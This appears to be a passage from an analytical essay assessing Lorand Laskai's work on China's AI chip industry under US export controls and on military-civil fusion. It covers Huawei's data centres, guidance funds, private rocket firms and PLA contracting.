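The difference is visible in single data centres. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate how much power Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia could supply to its computers, and Huawei's sales to estimate which chips it held. They estimated that the site had the equivalent of about 81,000 H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger is one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it has only about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that it will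 reach 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. DeepSeek plans a larger data centre in the same region, with at least 160,000 of a newer Huawei chip, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026).

Even Horinger relies partly on foreign technology. Most of its chips are Ascend 910Cs, and analysts who took one apart found processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Memory is now Huawei's main bottleneck. Of the 1.5 million chips it will make in 2026, Epoch AI thinks only about 240,000 will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that the best AI chips need. Another 750,000 will use a slower type that Chinese firms can make, and the rest depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory.

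China also still gets a lot of its computing power from American chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's total computing power through 2025, though this figure is very uncertain. Laskai predicted in 2019 that a wider embargo would offer more opportunities to "poke holes in it". He was right, but smuggled Nvidia chips also reduce demand for Chinese ones.

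### What the restrictions changed

China was pursuing self-reliance well before the blacklistings. In 2014, Xi revived the Mao-era slogan and the government started a national chip fund, which had 139 billion yuan in its first phase. As CNAS (2019) pointed out, both Made in China 2025 and the 2017 AI plan called for less dependence on foreign technology. Huawei designed its first AI chip for phones in 2017, and in 2018 it designed a server chip to rival Nvidia's and released CANN. Laskai and Toner listed MindSpore among the developments that followed the blacklisting, but Huawei announced it only three months afterwards and must have started work on it before the blacklisting.

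The restrictions did give Huawei customers. Epoch AI describes how export controls push Chinese AI companies to use Ascend chips, exposing faults that Huawei can then fix. Laskai expected something very similar to happen with Huawei's own suppliers. The restrictions also seem to have hardened official policy. MERICS regards the emphasis on AI sovereignty as fairly recent, since earlier official documents still called for international cooperation. The third phase of the chip fund, announced in 2024, was worth 340 billion yuan, although the second had already been larger than the first.

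But Laskai was writing about milder restrictions than those that followed. In June 2019 American controls covered American exports and foreign products containing a lot of American technology. The United States later extended them to stop TSMC from making Huawei's chips, and from October 2022 it restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China as a whole. Huawei turned to the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, which cannot buy the most advanced machines and will probably remain well behind TSMC until at least 2030. Such controls increase demand for Chinese chips and make them harder to produce.

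People still disagree about the result of the controls. *Backfire* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argued that Huawei had become more innovative than before the controls, and that sanctions often hurt American companies more than Chinese ones. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by Laskai's former employer, the Council on Foreign Relations, made the case for keeping the controls. It argued that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would provide more computing power than China could produce for itself until at least 2028 or 2029.

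Laskai's prediction fits Huawei better than Chinese AI as a whole. Huawei survived and now sells chips that its customers might never have bought if they could have freely bought Nvidia's. Chinese companies that build AI models have had to use fewer and worse chips. If Laskai was right about the market, unrestricted sales would have left China with a weaker chip industry and, quite possibly, better AI models.

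## How does Laskai judge China's military-civil fusion?

In his writing from 2018 to 2021, Laskai treated military-civil fusion as a serious attempt to fix a long-standing weakness in China's defence industry. He warned Americans against dismissing it, but thought many of them wrongly assumed China had already achieved its goal.

### What the policy covers

Chinese leaders want technology, money and skilled people to move more freely between the civilian economy and the defence industry. Tang calls the two directions in which technology can move "spin-off" and "spin-on" in *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*. In a spin-off, the military or a defence company releases technology for civilian use. In March 2017, for example, the People's Liberation Army (PLA) announced that it would declassify more than 3,000 defence patents. Laskai wrote mostly about spin-on, in which civilian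 firms sell technology to the military or work on its projects.

Deng Xiaoping pursued a version of the policy decades ago under the name "civil-military integration". Xi made fusion a national strategy in the mid-2010s, and in January 2017 he created a central commission to run it.

Laskai wrote "civil-military fusion" in 2018 and "military-civil fusion" from 2019. The Chinese term, *junmin ronghe*, puts the military first, and Kania and Laskai explained in a note to their 2021 CNAS report that they preferred the literal translation. This is presumably why he had switched in 2019. The switch does not reflect a change in the Chinese policy.

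### The argument in 2018

Laskai argued in his January 2018 Net Politics post that China's military was badly placed to work with the companies it needed for AI. American government money paid for the forerunners of the internet and handheld GPS, but companies now do most of the leading research on AI. The eleven state-owned enterprises that made up China's defence industry had largely cut themselves off from the rest of the economy, although foreigners often assumed that the state's power over business and the army let technology pass easily between them. Chinese scholars estimated that in 2010 less than 1 percent of civilian high-tech firms did any defence-related work. Baidu and Tencent had Communist Party committees, but these had not made it easy to turn the companies' technology into military power.

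Laskai also saw signs of change. In June 2017 a state defence conglomerate, China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), flew a record-breaking swarm of fixed-wing drones, using a commercial model from a company in Wuhan. The Strategic Support Force, then the PLA's branch for space, cyber and electronic warfare, had stationed officers inside a software company. He thought the effort's success was far from guaranteed, but that dismissing it would be unwise.

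He was more optimistic about the policy's chances in *Civil-Military Fusion and the PLA's Pursuit of Dominance in Emerging Technologies*, published by the Jamestown Foundation in April 2018. He wrote that earlier attempts had achieved little, but Xi had more control over the military than his predecessors. Xi had also put fusion into the national AI plan and other big programmes, which would bring money and attention to companies that interested the PLA. The PLA had opened more than 2,000 projects to private bidders in April 2017, and its air force had signed agreements with the retailer JD.com and the delivery company SF Express to build a logistics system that included drones.

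Laskai expected companies to emerge that would resemble Huawei and the surveillance camera maker Hikvision, which had grown by selling the government what it needed. But he and Kania later pointed out that most high-tech firms could earn more from civilian customers than from the military, which weakens the comparison.

Laskai's *In Drive for Tech Independence, Xi Doubles Down on Civil-Military Fusion*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, followed in May 2018, just after the United States blacklisted ZTE. Laskai now thought the leadership was getting serious about fusion after years of false starts, because it wanted core technologies such as semiconductors that had both commercial and military uses. But the obstacles had not changed. The chief engineer of China's defence industry regulator had listed "four insufficients": too little central planning, opening of the defence industry, sharing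 of military resources, and spin-off. Laskai thought the reforms would succeed only if they made it cheaper for private firms to contract with the PLA and gave the conglomerates a reason to work with those firms.

### Guidance funds

A guidance fund pools state money with other capital to steer investment towards state priorities. Chinese governments have set up many of these funds for military-civil fusion, and the sums they announce are very large.

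A fund's announced size can mislead. Suppose a city announces a 3 billion yuan fund for technology with both civilian and military uses. It puts in 1 billion yuan and hopes that banks and companies will provide the other 2 billion, but they provide only 500 million. The fund then has 1.5 billion yuan, half the announced amount. If it invests 1.2 billion of that in subsidiaries of a state defence conglomerate, at most 300 million is left for private start-ups, a tenth of the announced 3 billion.

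In May 2018 Laskai counted 362 billion yuan (about $57 billion) in stated capital across the seven largest fusion funds. One fund in the southern city of Foshan accounted for 200 billion, and a national fund for 114 billion. The smallest had 1.5 billion. The Foshan fund's stated capital was larger than that of the first phase of the national chip fund. Laskai told readers not to put much weight on these figures and to watch how the funds used the money.

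By 2021 he and Kania had counted more than 35 funds, with an expected total of 447 billion yuan, or $68.5 billion. If their count included the original seven, the others added only about 85 billion yuan, so a few very large funds still made up most of the total. They compared the total with the $44 million 2019 budget of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for working with commercial technology firms, but warned that the comparison could mislead. Most Chinese government funds have to raise about two-thirds of their capital from other sources, and officials often announce the amount they hope to raise. Some funds don't spend what they have, and others may pass the money back to the state-owned defence industry, whose dominance is part of the problem.

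### Private rocket companies

Space was one of the fields where Chinese experts most envied the American system. Days after SpaceX launched its Falcon Heavy rocket in February 2018, researchers at a Chinese aerospace academy complained that their own industry made too little use of resources outside the state sector. Laskai discussed this in "Building China's SpaceX", his testimony to the US-China Commission on 25 April 2019, when no Chinese start-up had yet put a payload in orbit.

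Several Chinese companies now routinely launch satellites into orbit. Galactic Energy has made 24 successful orbital launches and carried 94 commercial satellites for 30 customers, according to company figures in Global Times' *China's CERES-2 rocket returns to flight, placing four satellites into orbit* (2026). The 24th, on 7 November 2026, was the first success for its CERES-2 rocket, which failed on its first flight in January. Four days earlier, CAS Space's Kinetica-2 launched 18 satellites for Qianfan, a Chinese network that will provide internet access from low orbit. Deng (2026), in *Chinese private rocket launches 18 satellites, boosting low-orbit internet constellation*, calls the rocket privately developed, but CAS Space is a spin-off from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state institution.

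LandSpace has come closest to SpaceX's main achievement, the reusable rocket. On 19 August 2026 its Zhuque-3 put a satellite in orbit, and the first stage flew back and landed on its legs in Gansu province, according to Xinhua's *China launches Zhuque-3, achieving its first rocket recovery on land* (2026). It was China's first such recovery on land. All nine engines from the recovered stage have since passed firing tests, and LandSpace plans to fly a used rocket within six months. The company also wants to raise about 7.5 billion yuan on the Shanghai stock market, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Commercial Space Sector Rallies Ahead of Shenzhou-24 Launch* (2026).

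These companies have, at least technically, done what Laskai imagined in his title. They haven't overtaken the state, though. A month before LandSpace's landing, the first stage of a state-built Long March rocket came down into a net at sea. A successful commercial launch also doesn't show that the PLA has gained anything. A satellite internet network could be very useful to an army, and one of the satellites on Galactic Energy's November flight was for tracking objects in orbit (space situational awareness), which also has military uses. But these examples only show what the technology could do for the PLA. Kania (2023), in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, was similarly careful, telling the commission that fusion "may be especially impactful" in new domains such as space.

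### Four myths

By 2020 senior American officials were talking about fusion in speeches and using it to justify a wide range of policies. Kania and Laskai wrote their CNAS report for the incoming Biden administration and organised it around four beliefs they considered wrong or badly oversimplified.

Chinese leaders had been trying to do something like military-civil fusion since at least the early 1980s, well before Xi took power, with little success. In the 1990s and 2000s, officers sometimes kept buying from state conglomerates out of habit or because of bribes, even when a private company may have had a better product. In 2018, Laskai counted Xi's power among the reasons to expect more this time. By 2021, he and Kania saw Xi's personal attention as a sign of how stuck the reforms were. They thought Xi had dealt with military corruption but had essentially given up on reforming the big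 state-owned enterprises, so most of the conditions that defeated earlier attempts were still there.

Kania and Laskai thought it was too early to say whether fusion gives China a clear advantage over the United States. China can direct a lot of money at a problem for a long time, and they saw some progress in drones, robotics, launch vehicles and small satellites. But Chinese experts regarded the United States as the most "fused" country and looked to its laws and competitions for ideas. China would find it hard to copy the legal protection that lets an American company work with the government without fearing that a state-owned firm will take its technology.

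Kania and Laskai argued that Chinese law does not force companies to take part in military-civil fusion. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo had said that companies had to share technology with the military "under penalty of law", and the investor Peter Thiel had attributed the duty to a change in China's constitution. Kania and Laskai pointed out that the change was apparently to the Communist Party's constitution, which binds only party members and merely listed fusion among seven strategies. Other laws impose vague duties to help with national security, but none makes participation compulsory. A draft law on fusion had made little progress.

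They did not claim that a Chinese company could safely refuse the state. If a company has something the military badly wants, the military can get it without a law. But a modern weapon can have tens of thousands of components from thousands of suppliers, and officials can't run a system like that by seizing one invention at a time. Companies also find ways to resist. When regulators asked the ride-hailing company Didi for user data, it eventually handed the data over as paper printouts.

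Kania and Laskai argued that few private Chinese companies took part in military-civil fusion. Chinese experts estimated in 2019 that 2 percent of private high-tech firms did defence work, mostly in supporting roles. A licence could cost up to a million yuan and take years to get, and companies with foreign investors were not eligible. Universities were more involved: several hundred received military money, taught military students, did defence research or had laboratories for these purposes. Kania and Laskai therefore thought American institutions should choose Chinese partners carefully.

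Their case is strongest on the law, where they could check Pompeo's and Thiel's claims against the legal texts. It is weaker on how many companies take part, because a firm with foreign customers has good reason to keep quiet about military work. They acknowledged that a lack of evidence of Alibaba's or Huawei's participation did not prove that the companies weren't involved.

### Visas and other American responses

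In May 2020 President Trump ordered officials to deny or cancel visas for certain Chinese students and researchers with links to institutions involved in fusion. The order defined fusion as action "to acquire and divert foreign technologies". The State Department's web page *What is Military-Civil Fusion (MCF)?* also described theft as part of the strategy. Kania and Laskai objected that this defined technology transfer in general. Fusion is mainly a reform of how the Chinese military buys and develops technology at home. A visa rule based on the wrong definition could exclude harmless researchers and miss people who passed on technology without a visible link to a fusion programme.

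They therefore wanted Washington to concentrate on harmful behaviour and say less about the strategy itself. China was unlikely to drop fusion because Americans complained about it, and could easily reply that the Pentagon also works with private companies. In Defense One's *A Sharper Approach to China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy Begins by Dispelling Myths* (2021), they gave more specific advice:

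- Protect research better, improve cybersecurity in critical industries and prosecute people who steal technology.
- Define unacceptable conduct clearly enough for a Chinese company to know what will get it punished.
- Make it easier for companies that have transparent owners and stay out of military work to invest in the United States or get licences for American technology.
- Look harder at companies with warning signs, such as an internal Communist Party secretary or evidence of work on fusion.

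The idea was to make Chinese companies choose between the PLA and the world market. Kania and Laskai thought many would choose the market, since it usually offered more money. But one of their warning signs, the presence of a party secretary, would have been hard to use. As their report described, Xi was extending party committees across the technology industry, so a company could have a party secretary without doing any military work.

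### Fusion out of sight

American pressure changed Chinese behaviour, but partly by making it more secretive. Xi seems to have last mentioned fusion in public in 2019, and the term is missing from the national five-year plans of 2021 and 2026. *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2026), an article in The Diplomat, shows that the policy carried on. Provinces kept their fusion commissions. An appendix to Guangdong's 2021 plan mentioned a separate fusion plan that the province never published. A laboratory in Qingdao, founded with the PLA Navy's submarine academy, dropped "military-civil fusion" from its name but kept working on navy projects.

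The article concludes that analysts who rely on authoritative Chinese documents have consistently underestimated China's military ambitions. This is a fair warning about the kind of sources Laskai used, but it weakens the 2021 report less than it may seem. Kania and Laskai drew heavily on Chinese experts' complaints about licences, secrecy rules and state monopolies, which a government trying to look harmless would not need to invent. The article's evidence of concealment also comes from public Chinese sources. The article says fusion "requires" companies to help the military, but it cites no law that does so.

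It does undermine the report's claim that many institutions working with the military were fairly easy to identify because they advertised the work. Kania and Laskai had added "at least for the time being", and the claim held only briefly. Their plan to reward companies for avoiding the PLA would also reward companies for hiding their military work. They knew that companies' denials were not always credible and proposed audits and disclosure rules, but an American auditor would have trouble finding a classified Chinese contract.

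### Who supplies the PLA now?

The best recent evidence comes from contracts the PLA has published. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a CSET study by McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts from 2023 and 2024 and closely examined the 338 organisations that had won at least two. Nearly three-quarters of these organisations were companies that reported no state ownership. These companies won 764 contracts in total, more than either the state-owned enterprises or the research institutions. Two-thirds of the companies were founded after 2010.

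The organisations that won the most contracts were still mostly established suppliers. Eleven of the top fifteen were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defence ties, and CETC was among the leaders. Some universities without well-documented defence links also won contracts for products with clear military uses.

The three-quarters figure is consistent with the 2 percent in the 2021 report because it is a share of a small group of repeat suppliers, while the 2 percent is a share of all private high-tech firms. About 250 companies can make up most of that small group and still be a tiny part of China's technology industry. The contracts were also small. The 2,090 notices that gave a price totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each.

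The study supports Kania and Laskai's view that incentives matter more than coercion. The contracts attracted bids from 3,789 organisations, fewer than half of which won one. Military contracts can bring subsidies, better profit margins and a chance at later work that the PLA doesn't advertise. But the number of companies willing to bid suggests that the barriers had become lower than the 2021 report implied, at least for AI. McFaul and colleagues could not tell whether fusion policy was the cause. Their data leave out classified contracts, and they relied on what companies disclosed about their owners.

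In *Can the 15th Five-Year Plan Fix the People's Liberation Army's Procurement Bottlenecks?*, Liao and Arostegui (2026) describe a supposedly civilian procurement agent that was really a subsidiary of CETC and became implicated in a major leak of classified information in 2024. They think the ownership of many "private" firms in sensitive sectors is similarly misleading. They say that ten state-owned conglomerates still dominate the defence industry, that only about 2,000 civilian firms had approval as defence suppliers by 2019, and that the draft fusion law remains unpublished. But they also credit the reforms with real gains in research on AI, quantum science and aerospace.

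China's new five-year plan calls for better "green channels" to bring advanced civilian technology into the military faster, which suggests that its leaders are not satisfied either. Tang sees these special routes as a hint that the ordinary ones still don't work well, but warns that the PLA made substantial progress over the past decade despite such inefficiencies. Kania and Laskai paid less attention to that possibility. A military can become much stronger while its procurement system remains wasteful, especially if it has a lot of money and needs only a few hundred good private suppliers.
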